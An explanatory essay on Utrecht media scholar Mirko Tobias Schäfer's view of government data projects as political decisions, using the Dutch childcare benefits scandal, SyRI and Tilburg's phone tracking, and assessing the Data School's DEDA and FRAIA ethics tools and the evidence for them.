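# Mirko Tobias Schäfer on data ethics and accountable algorithm use in government

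## Who Schäfer is and why Dutch government algorithms became a public issue

Mirko Tobias Schäfer is a media scholar at Utrecht University in the Netherlands who studies how public bodies use data and algorithms. An algorithm is a set of rules that turns input data into a score, a selection or a decision. People may write the rules, or a computer may learn them from past cases. Dutch ministries and municipalities used algorithms for years with little public notice until the late 2010s, when it emerged that the tax authority had treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters and demanded their childcare benefits back, and that it had used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose whom to check.

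### From online culture to public administration

Schäfer came to the subject from media studies rather than computer science or law. He earned a master's degree in theatre, film and media at the University of Vienna in 2002 and a doctorate in digital culture at Utrecht in 2008, according to his *Biography*. His thesis, on internet users who make and remake cultural products, became the book *Bastard Culture!* in 2011. The introduction to his *Interview on Entrepreneurial Research* credits the book with debunking early, overly optimistic claims about online participation.

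In 2013 Schäfer and Thomas Boeschoten started the Utrecht Data School, where students learned data analysis by doing applied research in small groups. In 2017 he and the media scholar Karin van Es edited *The Datafied Society*, a volume on studying culture through data. By then his work also involved public administration, and he had spent part of 2016 as a fellow at a school of governance in Duisburg, Germany.

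He is now an associate professor in two faculties. Utrecht University's staff page, *Dr. M.T. (Mirko) Schaefer*, lists him under media and performance studies in the humanities and under information and computing sciences. He also sits on a committee that has advised the finance ministry, the tax administration, customs and the benefits agency on risk models since March 2023, according to Utrecht University's *Mirko Schäfer member of new advisory committee for governmental institutions*. These organisations were at the centre of the scandal that drew public attention to his subject.

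The group he co-founded is now called the Data School. Schäfer leads it on the science side and Van Es on the humanities side, and Iris Muis has long managed the team. It researches political debate on social media and the responsible use of data and AI. Its partners are mostly public bodies and media organisations. For governments, it trains officials and city councillors and develops impact assessments, which are structured reviews of a system's likely effects, ideally made before anyone buys, builds or uses the system. Its best-known products are DEDA, a workshop for project teams, and FRAIA, a questionnaire on fundamental rights.

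Schäfer calls this way of working "entrepreneurial research". In an interview for Aarhus University's *Mirko Schäfer*, he explained that the group looks for a problem that an outside organisation has, helps to solve it, and uses the access it gains for academic work. He distinguished this from selling research results for profit. But the partners do pay, so the Data School is largely independent of the usual research grants. The arrangement lets researchers closely observe officials at work. It also means that the group earns money from the kind of organisation it studies, which matters when its own members report on how well its tools perform.

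### What the government uses algorithms for

Much of the Dutch government's use of algorithms is routine. Digital Government's *Algorithms*, a Dutch government page for professionals, gives the example of helping citizens quickly with applications for public services. An algorithm that only speeds up the handling of a form takes nothing away from anyone, and if it misplaces a form, the likely result is a delay.

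From 2012, DUO, the agency that pays out Dutch student loans, used an algorithm built in-house to help check whether it had allocated the loans rightfully. Verfassungsblog's *A Scandal on AI in Administration, Again* (2023) describes this as the Dutch state's second wrongful use of an algorithm, after the childcare benefits affair. An algorithm used this way influences which students come under suspicion, and those students may never learn why.

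Schäfer and his colleagues usually speak of data projects, a wider term than AI. A data project is any plan by a public body to collect, combine or analyse data for a policy purpose, however simple the technology. Nelly Clausen, then a researcher at the Data School, and Schäfer describe an example in their chapter on applied data ethics in a German handbook of digital administration edited by Krause, Schachtner and Thapa. From 2010 the city of Tilburg offered free Wi-Fi in its centre and around the station. The network picked up the unique identification numbers of passing phones, including phones that had not connected to it, and nobody had asked the owners for permission. Local businesses could buy the numbers and location data for €17,000 a year. The city shut the network down in 2019 after concluding that it had too little control over who could access the data and how they used it.

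Although the Tilburg project did not use machine learning, it still involved public values, which a government is expected to protect in all it does. These include equal treatment, privacy, lawfulness and openness.

In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were still experiments, and 88% of the organisations used no more than three. Few of the systems appeared in the Algorithm Register, the public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The count excludes municipalities, simpler scoring rules and data projects like Tilburg's, so it understates how much Dutch government bodies use algorithms and data.

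### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state refunds part of what parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the scheme for its 2020 report on how the tax authority handled applicants' nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The benefits branch of the tax authority paid in advance, largely on trust, and checked later. If it then decided that a family had no right to the money, it claimed it back, sometimes thousands of euros at once.

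A system built on trust is open to abuse, and from 2011 political choices pushed the branch towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

In 2013 the branch began to use what it called a risk classification model. It worked like this:

1. The branch trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
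2. The model compared new applications, and changes to existing ones, with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre.
3. Each application received a score between 0 and 1. The more it resembled the incorrect examples, the higher the score.
4. Every month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to employees for a manual check. The employees could not see which indicators had produced the score.
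5. During the check the branch could hold back payment and ask the parent for documents.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though the head of the branch told investigators that this alone could not produce a high score. The branch's scorecards confirm that the model used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority dated its use back to 2013. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the practice discriminatory because the aim did not justify sorting people by nationality. Amnesty International called it racial profiling (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The tax authority said it dropped the indicator because nationality no longer helped to predict errors when staff retrained the model, and did not cite discrimination as a reason.

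The model treated Dutch citizens with a second passport as Dutch, so dual nationality did not affect their scores, although accounts of the affair often imply that it did. However, the branch kept records of second nationalities that it had no right to hold. It also used applicants' nationality in a separate effort to look for organised fraud, in which staff ran searches and requested lists of everyone with a particular nationality. The regulator found both practices unlawful and the second also discriminatory.

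How much of the damage did the algorithm do, then? It helped to decide whom officials looked at. What happened to a parent after that was mostly the work of officials and the rules they followed. The grounds on which the state now recognises parents as victims make this fairly clear. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, state secretary Sandra Palmen listed the five signs that the branch had been biased against an individual parent:

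- it stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case;
- it demanded too many documents;
- it ran a "zero tolerance" investigation;
- it noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it;
- it cut or refused the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of the five mentions a risk score. Clausen and Schäfer condense the whole affair considerably by calling it a discriminatory data project.

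The branch also failed at accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), and journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not find out how the model worked either. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks and that the authority held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits branch admitted that this was incorrect or incomplete.

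By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the official progress report on compensation. Each is entitled to at least €30,000. The figure counts parents, not families, and because the grounds for recognition are so broad, it is not the number of people an algorithm accused. It is also disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Palmen called this incorrect and incomplete, arguing that postal records show only that the branch sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to reopen the assessments, saying this would be hard to carry out and would cause great unrest among parents. Unless they are reopened, the dispute is unlikely to be settled.

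Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in 2021. A parliamentary report had found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. That November, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

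The fine is far smaller than the €11.3 billion the government has budgeted for putting things right, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. The cabinet wants to complete financial compensation by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that it is expected to miss that date, and that each extra year would cost about €200 million.

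### Plenty of principles, little help

The Data School had started working on these problems before the scandal became public. It developed DEDA in 2016 with data analysts at the City of Utrecht, after both had run into a lack of guidelines for responsible data use, according to Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*.

Companies, governments and expert groups began to publish principles for data and AI, and the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has catalogued more than 150 sets. Data ethics, the study and practice of judging the moral questions raised by collecting, analysing and acting on data, grew alongside them. Clausen and Schäfer think the guidelines fill a gap left by legislators, but do not fill it well. Apart from the EU's data protection law, there were few rules on data and AI. Most of the guidelines name abstract values, above all transparency,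 privacy and security, and cover autonomy and human dignity much less. They are little help to an official who has to decide which data to put into a model. Officials are not obliged to apply them, and nobody checks whether they do.

Clausen and Schäfer cite a complaint by the association of Dutch municipalities that its members receive no money to implement guidelines, and that the people who write the guidelines do not consider how they will be carried out. A narrow definition of AI also creates a loophole, because it can exempt cruder systems such as SyRI, a government system for flagging possible welfare fraud.

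Clausen and Schäfer suspect that many data projects go ahead without any explicit thought about values. Their evidence is thin, since they are only guessing that this was true of many of the roughly 80 AI projects they cite in the German public administration. They also grant that professional integrity and an organisation's own quality standards can lead to careful work without a guideline. The Netherlands Court of Audit later provided better evidence, at least for the Dutch central government, where organisations said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of their AI systems.

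The childcare case fits this diagnosis only in part, because data protection law already prohibited what the benefits branch did with nationality. The branch continued for years, until outsiders tipped off the regulator. The problem is not over for the tax authority. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom wrote in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the regulator had found half of the tax authority's algorithms, including some that check tax returns, to be unsubstantiated and discriminatory. The tax authority considers that exaggerated, since the regulator's letter only "questions" whether the algorithms comply with the law.

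Schäfer starts from the political and ethical choices behind a government's use of data, rather than from guidelines or law. In a 2019 interview with the journalist Bart Van Moerkerke, *There is a political and ethical component to data*, he said that governments make such choices when they decide what to analyse, which data and algorithms to use, and what to use them for. Better technology will not make those choices, so responsible use depends on how an organisation decides, what its officials understand and who can question them.

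## Why Schäfer calls a data project a political decision

Schäfer's claim goes further than the familiar warning that data can be biased. Schäfer, in *Data, ethics and accountability*, the English text of the 2019 interview, treats starting a data project as a political decision even if the data are good and the software works. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Data do not lie in the ground like oil. Somebody decided to collect and store some things and not others.
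2. The people who build a model put assumptions about other people into it.
3. Choosing which problem to analyse, and what to do with the result, favours some values and some groups over others.
4. The choice therefore belongs to people who answer for it politically, and who can explain how the system works.

VNG's *Omgekeerd medebewind met nullen en enen* (2022), an essay for the association of Dutch municipalities, likewise states that using data and algorithms is not neutral and so always involves political judgment. Schäfer does not go quite that far, because he grants that some algorithms have no impact on people, such as one that predicts when a watermill will break down. This limits his claim to projects that affect people, which still covers most of what a municipality would want to do with data about its residents.

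### What the data leave out

The Dutch police use a system that maps where crimes are likely. Schäfer recounts that recorded bicycle thefts fell sharply in one neighbourhood. Investigative journalists at Investico found that two police stations had closed and people had stopped reporting thefts. Because the figures included only reported thefts, someone might have wrongly credited police patrols with the drop.

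The police station example shows that data depend on how an organisation works, but it shows little political choice, since police stations are not closed in order to distort crime maps. A roundabout discussed at a workshop in the province of Utrecht is a better example. Sensors there measured noise all day, but the province based its policy on the daily average, which was also the only figure open to the public. Peters and Schouten (2021) report in *De democratische duiding van data*, a collection on data in provincial government, that residents suffered mostly from the morning and evening peaks, so the average did not support their complaint. Someone had chosen to leave the peaks out, and this put the residents at a disadvantage.

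### Assumptions about people

The Leefbaarheidsbarometer is a Dutch government index of how pleasant neighbourhoods are to live in. The Rotterdam district where Schäfer had lived happily for many years scored low. One of the factors, he says, was the number of residents with a "non-Western" migration background. If that factor lowers the score, a district's score rises when such residents move out, even if nothing else changes. Even if the factor is included only because it helps predict how people rate their surroundings, a city that uses the index to decide where to intervene would be acting on whatever prejudice went into those ratings.

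According to Schäfer, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system to detect benefit fraud that was so strict that a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth was enough for it to accuse someone. He says it wrongly accused 20,000 people. The system in effect assumed that unemployed people who made a mistake on a form were probably lying.

Schäfer then points out that a government could also build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied for them. Much of the data would be the same, so the data cannot be the reason Michigan looked for cheats. This system would also make mistakes and search through people's private records, but anyone it wrongly selected would get a useless letter instead of an accusation of fraud.

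### What a correct prediction leaves open

Schäfer's example of early school leaving is stronger than these cases, which all involve something going wrong, because he assumes that the algorithm predicts fairly well. Better data would not settle the matter, since the municipality still has to decide what to do with its list of pupils. It has to decide whether a bureaucrat or someone who knows the young people's world should approach the children and their parents, and whether parents can keep their child's data out of the analysis. It also has to consider what happens if a recruiter gets hold of the list years later and uses it to reject applicants. However accurate the prediction is, officials can use it to support a group or to stigmatise it.

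Somebody therefore has to make a choice about values. That does not by itself mean a politician should make it, because civil servants make such choices every day under delegated powers. Schäfer's reason for wanting a politician to decide is accountability. An alderman, a member of a municipality's executive, need not be able to program the algorithm but must understand its logic and be able to defend it to the council, the media and the public. He worries about engineers who do not understand the social world and technocrats who do not understand technology.

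Research within the province of South Holland found something similar. The province's ethics adviser, interviewed in the collection edited by Peters and Schouten, said many policy staff could recognise ethical questions in their own field but knew too little about data. Ethical awareness was lower where knowledge of data was greatest.

### SyRI: from fraud to a stereotype

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, is a test case for this argument. The Dutch government developed it to detect possible fraud, mainly among people on welfare, and municipalities used it between 2015 and 2019. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (Wieringa, 2023) reconstructs its history from official documents, press reports and the court hearing.

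The system could draw on nearly everything the state knew about a person, including work, fines, taxes, property, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. It linked these records, looked for discrepancies and produced a shortlist of people to investigate. The state called the system a simple decision tree, but the legislation allowed other techniques, and outsiders never learned exactly which one it used.

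Both the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had objected beforehand. They doubted that the intrusion was proportionate and that the government had chosen the least intrusive option. Both houses of parliament nevertheless passed the legislation without debate. Four municipalities then ran five projects, all in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods", with high rates of poverty, crime and welfare use:

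- Eindhoven began in 2015. Because of poor data, the team had to work around the system for half of the investigation, and it did not use SyRI at all for the other half.
- Rotterdam began in 2016 and gave up after a month for lack of capacity.
- Capelle aan den IJssel also began in 2016. SyRI led to no insights that other methods had not already produced, and officials followed up none of its leads.
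- Haarlem had just started by March 2018 and cancelled in 2019 for lack of time.
- Rotterdam tried again around the same time, in the districts of Bloemhof and Hillesluis. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb cancelled the project in July 2019, after months of debate in the council and protests by residents.

In March 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and individuals sued the state. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief that warned of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

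Wieringa writes that the judges accepted that the state had a pressing need for such systems to fight fraud, but found that a "fair balance" was missing. Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, attributes the breach to a system that nobody could see into or control. The ministry did not appeal and announced that it would learn from the case and create a new system.

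Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen write in *Responsible and accountable algorithmization* that the court judged SyRI "discriminatory". Discrimination was a risk in the case, but the court based its ruling on privacy.

Clausen and Schäfer make a different criticism in the handbook edited by Krause and colleagues. SyRI's makers wanted to identify fraud in general, but a specific stereotype of the fraudster came to guide the analysis in the two Rotterdam districts. Residents came under suspicion because of their social and economic position, which violated the presumption of innocence. Clausen and Schäfer take this point from an earlier article by Wieringa and two colleagues.

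The choice of neighbourhoods supports the charge better than anything known about the software. A program can look for contradictions between tax and benefit records without a profile of a typical cheat. But if officials run it only in poor districts, it will never flag a tax evader in a wealthy suburb. At least the decision about where to look relied on a stereotype, and Schäfer calls this sort of decision political.

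### Five principles for local government

Officials who accept this still need a standard for their decisions. Schäfer proposed one in 2019 with Albert Meijer, a professor of public innovation at Utrecht, and Martiene Branderhorst, the top civil servant of the municipality of Gouda. Their article appeared in *Lokaal en regionaal bestuur in de digitale samenleving*, a special issue of the Dutch public administration journal Bestuurswetenschappen, and Peters and Schouten included a shorter version in their collection.

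The shorter version begins with Lekstroom, a region that uses an algorithm to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud and investigates the ten with the highest scores. To prevent discrimination, the region leaves out origin, ethnicity, religion, place of residence and medical situation. Meijer, Schäfer and Branderhorst use the case to show that choosing an algorithm involves deciding what is desirable as well as what is effective. They took five principles of good governance from the scholar Frank Hendriks and worked out what each requires of a digital government, with help from a workshop of about 25 local officials and researchers.

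| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Participation | Prompt and active openness; digital and human ways to take part; a say for citizens in the design of sensitive algorithms |
| Effectiveness | Proportionate use of technology; data that fit the problem and are not merely at hand; quick correction of policies that fail |
| Learning capacity | Continual adjustment of systems and of employees' skills, with input from citizens |
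| Procedural justice | No discrimination or bias; decisions that people can understand; protection against data leaks |
| Accountability | Explanations to citizens as well as to elected bodies; human review of objections and appeals |

SyRI would have failed several of the principles, above all proportionate use and decisions that people can understand. But the principles are not ranked, so an official whose model finds a lot of fraud but cannot be explained gets no guidance on how to choose between effectiveness and procedural justice. Clausen and Schäfer later complained that other people's guidelines were too abstract to apply, and this list has some of the same weakness. Its authors called it a first step and asked others to help develop it.

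Some of the article also fits poorly with the interview of the same year. In the interview, Schäfer has doubts about citizen participation in data projects, while the article proposes letting citizens comment on an algorithm much as they do on a zoning plan. The article also suggests that algorithms should account for their decisions, as if they were "actors". An algorithm cannot face consequences, so it cannot be accountable in the ordinary sense. The interview is more convincing on this point because in it the alderman has to do the explaining.

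### Can testing replace the debate?

An engineer could object that many of these failures are plain defects, which people find by testing, not by talking about values. The cases give this a good deal of support. A trial on a sample of old files would probably have shown Michigan's agency that it was accusing innocent people. Schäfer also mentions an American algorithm for predicting reoffending, which rated black people with minor offences as riskier than white people with serious ones. Journalists exposed this by testing the predictions against who had actually reoffended. In Eindhoven, SyRI's data were too poor for the system to work properly.

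Sometimes the technical remedy is the right one. The province of Utrecht found that the police recorded only a small share of road accidents, so it used data from ambulances and hospitals to get a more complete record. But Peters and Schouten report that the discussion of this plan at the provincial workshop soon moved to who should be allowed to see which data, a question that no test could settle.

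To judge a test's results, someone also has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud found. Measuring the error rate doesn't settle this. Better data would have allowed SyRI to search the same poor districts more efficiently. Wieringa therefore regards technical solutions as part of the answer, but one that doesn't change the underlying assumptions and imbalances of power. Meijer and Grimmelikhuijsen add that decades of research on government computing show that a system's effects depend on the organisation around it as well as on its design.

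So testing cannot replace the political decision, but the objection does reveal a gap in Schäfer's advice. In the interview he talks at length about awareness, skills and open communication but hardly mentions measuring errors. A municipality could follow his advice conscientiously and still build a system like Michigan's.

### Rights are not up for debate

A lawyer could raise a more serious objection. If a data project is a political decision, a majority might seem free to decide that catching fraud matters more than privacy. Fundamental rights exist to prevent that, and a court struck down the SyRI legislation. Ethical codes have no such force. After the 2019 article, the interior ministry commissioned a fuller code from Utrecht University. In *Code Goed Digitaal Openbaar Bestuur (CODIO)*, Meijer and Ruijer (2021) state that it contains no legally enforceable norms and does not replace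 the law. Wieringa also holds that ethics often needs "teeth", such as regulation.

The court ruled on the SyRI legislation about five years after the first SyRI project began. Parliament had passed that legislation without debate and against the advice of two official bodies. Wieringa concludes that accountability for algorithms depends mainly on politicians paying attention beforehand, and that when they don't, others find it very hard to repair the damage. In Bloemhof and Hillesluis, the mayor ended the project seven months before the judgment, though the lawsuit had by then helped make SyRI a public issue, so the credit does not belong to local politics alone.

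Politicians also have decisions to make under Article 8. Its second paragraph sets conditions under which a state may interfere with private life, and Dommering (2020), in a case note on the judgment (*NJ 2020/386*), concludes that SyRI failed under that paragraph. A government that wants a new system must itself weigh the system's purpose against the interference with private life before a judge can review that balance. The law gives much less guidance on whether an index should count migrants, or who should visit a pupil at home who may drop out.

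Still, the objection rules out reading Schäfer as treating rights as just some values among others. Clausen and Schäfer seem to accept this. They write that, ideally, those in charge would decide in advance which values a project may never restrict and which it may restrict under certain conditions. For fundamental rights, part of that decision is already set by law.

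## How officials are meant to deliberate, and whether it works

In the handbook edited by Krause and colleagues, Clausen and Schäfer admit that those in charge do not usually decide in advance which values a data project may restrict. They name four groups that have to act: the decision-makers who want the project, the civil servants who carry it out, the elected representatives who oversee them, and the citizens it affects. The Data School made DEDA and FRAIA mainly for the civil servants, who often have to raise questions their superiors skipped.

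### What managers and civil servants need

According to Clausen and Schäfer, municipal staff noticed before their superiors did that data projects tend to be political. The superiors saw a plan to predict which residents will fall below the poverty line as an IT project that would save time.

Decision-makers therefore need to recognise the problem and provide both rules for buying, building and using such systems and enough capable staff to follow them. The Data School tries to reach them through the DataWorkplace, a research project in which researchers and managers from local and regional government choose the questions together. South Holland, one of the participants, became the first province to employ a full-time ethics adviser, who reports to the directors alongside the data protection officers. The other eleven provinces have a similar role, but it isn't full-time.

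Employing a data protection officer does not guarantee that the officer will hear about projects early. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Values and Technological Change*, describe a large municipality whose data protection officer first heard of a project at the workshop held to review it. He told the researchers afterwards that he would never approve of it. In the same workshop, nobody from the municipality could explain why the project needed the techniques that an outside firm had recommended. Elsewhere, participants did not understand the difference between anonymised data, which nobody should be able to trace back to a person, and pseudonymised data, which someone with the key can trace back.

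Schäfer wants aldermen to understand an algorithm's logic and be able to defend it. One participant believed that the responsible alderwoman had made her decision without being properly informed. The researchers, who include Schäfer, heard similar accounts in many organisations.

### A DEDA workshop from start to finish

DEDA grew out of eight interviews in the winter of 2015–16, mostly with staff of the City of Utrecht, and several rounds of testing. In an early version, officials viewed their project through ethical theories such as utilitarianism. Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021) report in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* that academics coped well with this but civil servants found it confusing. In a later version, officials instead compared the project with their organisation's own values.

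Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026) describes the current version, which uses a large poster and takes three to four hours:

1. The organiser chooses a real project and invites people with different expertise, four to eight for each poster. A group might include a data analyst, a privacy officer, a policy adviser and an alderman.
2. The participants write down the values that matter to them and to their organisation.
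3. They answer technical questions about where the data come from, how the algorithm works, whether the data are anonymous, how to present the results and who may reuse them.
4. They turn to privacy, bias, communication, the effect on the organisation's own staff, and what might happen to the data later.
5. Each participant sticks their values on the part of the poster where the project serves them best. If a value fits nowhere, the group discusses whether to change the project.
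6. The group answers four closing questions and agrees on what to do next.

The answers and action points stay on the poster, which can serve as the basis for a report on what the group chose and rejected. Franzke and colleagues argue that this creates accountability, because a journalist, councillor or citizen could later ask for the reasons behind a design. They could only do so if they knew that the workshop had taken place.

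Schäfer's 2019 advice hardly mentioned measuring errors, and the 2020 list of questions had none about how often a model is wrong. The current handbook, from 2026, partly fills this gap by explaining several measures. One is precision, the number of people a model flags correctly divided by everyone it flags. If a municipality investigates 100 flagged residents for fraud and 20 have committed it, precision is 20% and 80 people were wrongly suspected.

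### Working through Tilburg's Wi-Fi tracking

Clausen and Schäfer use Tilburg's tracking of phones in the city centre to show which questions an organisation should ask. They do not claim that the city ever held a DEDA workshop on it, so this is an exercise in hindsight. With their questions, a group would have found roughly the following:

| Question | Answer in Tilburg |
|---|---|
| Who has access to the data? | Local businesses that paid, and the company running the network, which stored the data |
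| Do people know about it? | It is unclear whether the city put up any signs |
| Can they refuse? | Only through the network company, if they knew which one it was, or by switching off Wi-Fi on their phone |
| Who manages the data? | The city, which did not have enough control to do so |
| Is it wise to sell the data? | A buyer could combine them with customer profiles and work out who had walked past |

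Even the opt-out was weaker than it sounds, because the network still picked up the phone's number before filtering it out of the database.

If a participant had written down "transparency", the group would have struggled to place it on the poster at the fifth step and would have had to discuss a different design, such as counting passers-by anonymously. Some other municipalities switched to anonymous counting after the debate about Tilburg, and others suspended their tracking.

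But much of this was a legal problem. The MAC addresses collected from people's phones are personal data, and the city had a duty to tell people it was collecting them. A privacy officer with some authority could have stopped the project without any discussion of values. The workshop is more useful for the last question in the table. Even if every passer-by had agreed to the tracking, the city would still have had to decide whether a local government should sell data about its residents' movements to shops.

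### How a rights test differs

FRAIA deals with matters the organisation is not free to decide for itself. Janneke Gerards, Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Muis wrote it for the interior ministry, and it has four parts. The first covers why an organisation wants the algorithm and which public values are involved. The second covers the data and the model, and the third covers how the organisation will buy, introduce and supervise the system, including whether people can complain. In the fourth, the team identifies which fundamental rights the algorithm affects and how seriously, and weighs those effects against the expected benefits.

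A DEDA group may conclude that a value matters little to its project. The Data School gives the example of loyalty in a project that counts passers-by anonymously. A FRAIA team cannot dismiss privacy or equal treatment in this way, because these rights bind the government whatever its staff value. This partly answers the lawyer's objection that rights are not up for debate.

A rights test can miss serious ethical problems. In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe trials in which the algorithm infringed no fundamental right but raised ethical problems so serious that the case had to go back to the people responsible. They also stress that a favourable result is no reason to go ahead with an algorithm, although disproportionate harm to rights is a reason to change or abandon it.

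### What the studies measured

Franzke and colleagues collected 136 survey responses from participants in 12 DEDA workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Participants rated their agreement with five statements, such as "I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects", before and after the workshop. Their ratings rose on all five, most among people whose initial ratings were low.

Survey participants reported feeling better informed after an afternoon on data ethics, which is not surprising. There was no comparison group, and people who rate themselves low have the most room to rise. Franzke and colleagues do not report the size of the increase. They acknowledge that the answers are subjective and that they know little about how DEDA works when others run it. Each workshop ended with a decision on whether to continue the project and under what conditions. A count of those decisions would have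 been more informative than the survey, but they do not give one.

Siffels and colleagues studied behaviour instead, analysing the researchers' notes from 11 of more than 60 workshops. In one workshop, a government organisation was choosing between a personalised website and one that looked the same to everyone. The choice had seemed uncontroversial until the participants realised that, with a personalised website, citizens would no longer have equal access to government information. They concluded that they had no mandate to decide this and that politicians should do so. The case illustrates Schäfer's argument very well, but the researchers do not know what the organisations did after their workshops.

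The FRAIA trials were larger and better documented. In 2023 the interior ministry paid for fifteen of them. Utrecht University guided eight, and Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of government IT specialists, guided the rest. Straatman and colleagues describe a standard format of five hours, usually spread over two or three days, with an interview beforehand and an evaluation afterwards. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. Eight of the trials were municipal projects. Two provinces, the tax administration and the military police also took part.

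Participants who had been sceptical were pleasantly surprised, and many valued hearing how colleagues from other fields had made their choices. They also found the process slow and some questions unclear, and several organisations could not tell when they had answered a question well enough.

Conditions were favourable because the organisations had volunteered, which also made it less likely that any would bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. Even so, the organisers struggled to find enough volunteers. Almost all tested an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, by which point changes cost more.

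The evaluators asked participants what they would do with the results, since it was too early to ask what they had done. The university does not normally see the completed form. In *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025) draw practical advice from the same fifteen trials and call for an informal community of FRAIA users.

This research suggests that the tools get people from different departments to talk and help them notice problems, but none of it counts how many projects officials changed or stopped because of a review. It is also unknown whether citizens are better off. The problem extends beyond the Data School. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (2025), a literature review, describes the empirical research on how public bodies put such principles into practice as fragmented.

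### Deliberate delay

Clausen and Schäfer write that the visible effect of applied data ethics is best described as a deliberate delay. Organisations that would previously have launched a project immediately now more often stop to ask critical questions first. Clausen and Schäfer explicitly decline to credit their own work for this greater awareness, although Dutch officials often refer to the Data School's tools.

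That restraint is justified, because the childcare benefits scandal, the SyRI judgment and European data protection law all gave officials reasons to be careful during the same years. A delay is useful if it comes before the contract is signed and someone uses it to change the plan. In Tilburg, a few weeks of questions before the tracking began would have been a small burden compared with shutting the network down later. But Clausen and Schäfer give no figures on how long projects now wait or what happens to them afterwards.

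### Reluctant participants and green lights

Nobody has to use DEDA unless their organisation demands it, so the people who most need it can stay away. Compulsory review, the obvious remedy, had problems in one city that Siffels and colleagues observed, where the council required an ethical assessment of every data project. Project managers treated the workshop as a chore, and it came so late that the design was hard to change. Some participants looked for ways to present the project differently, such as calling it a pilot. In a few cases, people treated DEDA as a test their project could pass to get approval.

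The moderators reply that they tell participants a workshop cannot replace political debate, and that most accept this. They see themselves as experts who set out the options and leave the decision to others. Rijks ICT Gilde likewise gave no verdict on the algorithms in the FRAIA trials. This approach keeps responsibility with the organisation, where Schäfer thinks it belongs. But it also lets a determined project manager record every objection and go ahead anyway, so someone with the power to refuse has to read the result.

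The time FRAIA takes is a weaker objection. Five hours with four to eight people is 20 to 40 working hours, plus preparation, which is little for a system that may affect thousands of residents. But it is a burden for a small municipality with few staff, and some outside developers said they would have to charge for their time. Most organisations in the trials also complained that FRAIA overlaps with the privacy assessment that European law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Straatman and colleagues recommend merging the two and developing a short preliminary scan, so that only high-risk algorithms need the full process.

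Both tools also depend on a good facilitator. Franzke and colleagues found that groups without one might look for loopholes or postpone the difficult questions, so they require an organisation to use a facilitator at first. After the FRAIA trials, some organisations felt able to continue alone and others did not. The Data School trains officials as facilitators. Clausen and Schäfer expected about 200 people to have learned to use FRAIA by the end of 2022. Straatman and colleagues suggest a government-wide pool of trainers, which would help small organisations and make them less dependent on Utrecht.

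### Can the makers judge their own tools?

Most of this evidence is not independent, because it comes from people who designed the tools, run the sessions or sell the training. Muis co-wrote FRAIA and both publications on its trials. Rijks ICT Gilde provided a second perspective, but it belongs to the ministry that commissioned FRAIA and wanted to promote its use.

In what Schäfer calls "entrepreneurial research", researchers give organisations practical help in exchange for access. Siffels, Schäfer and their colleagues acknowledge that fees for DEDA workshops fund their research. Organisations let them in as experts, not just as observers. They concede that shaping the projects they study makes them "complicit", but argue that they learn more this way than they could from a distance.

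They have a point, because an outsider with a questionnaire would probably not have heard the data protection officer's complaint or watched project managers look for a way around the ethical questions. These findings are also unflattering to DEDA, so a researcher who only wanted to sell workshops would have had little reason to publish them. The argument is much less convincing as support for the claim that the tools work. To test that claim, someone without a stake in the answer would need to return a year later and compare the project with what the group had agreed. Access gained through entrepreneurial research could make such a study possible, if the Data School let others carry it out.

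### Performance reviews for AI

A review before launch also goes out of date. Franzke and colleagues noted that a self-learning algorithm may change until it no longer meets the conditions of its assessment, and that an election can change the political values a model is supposed to reflect.

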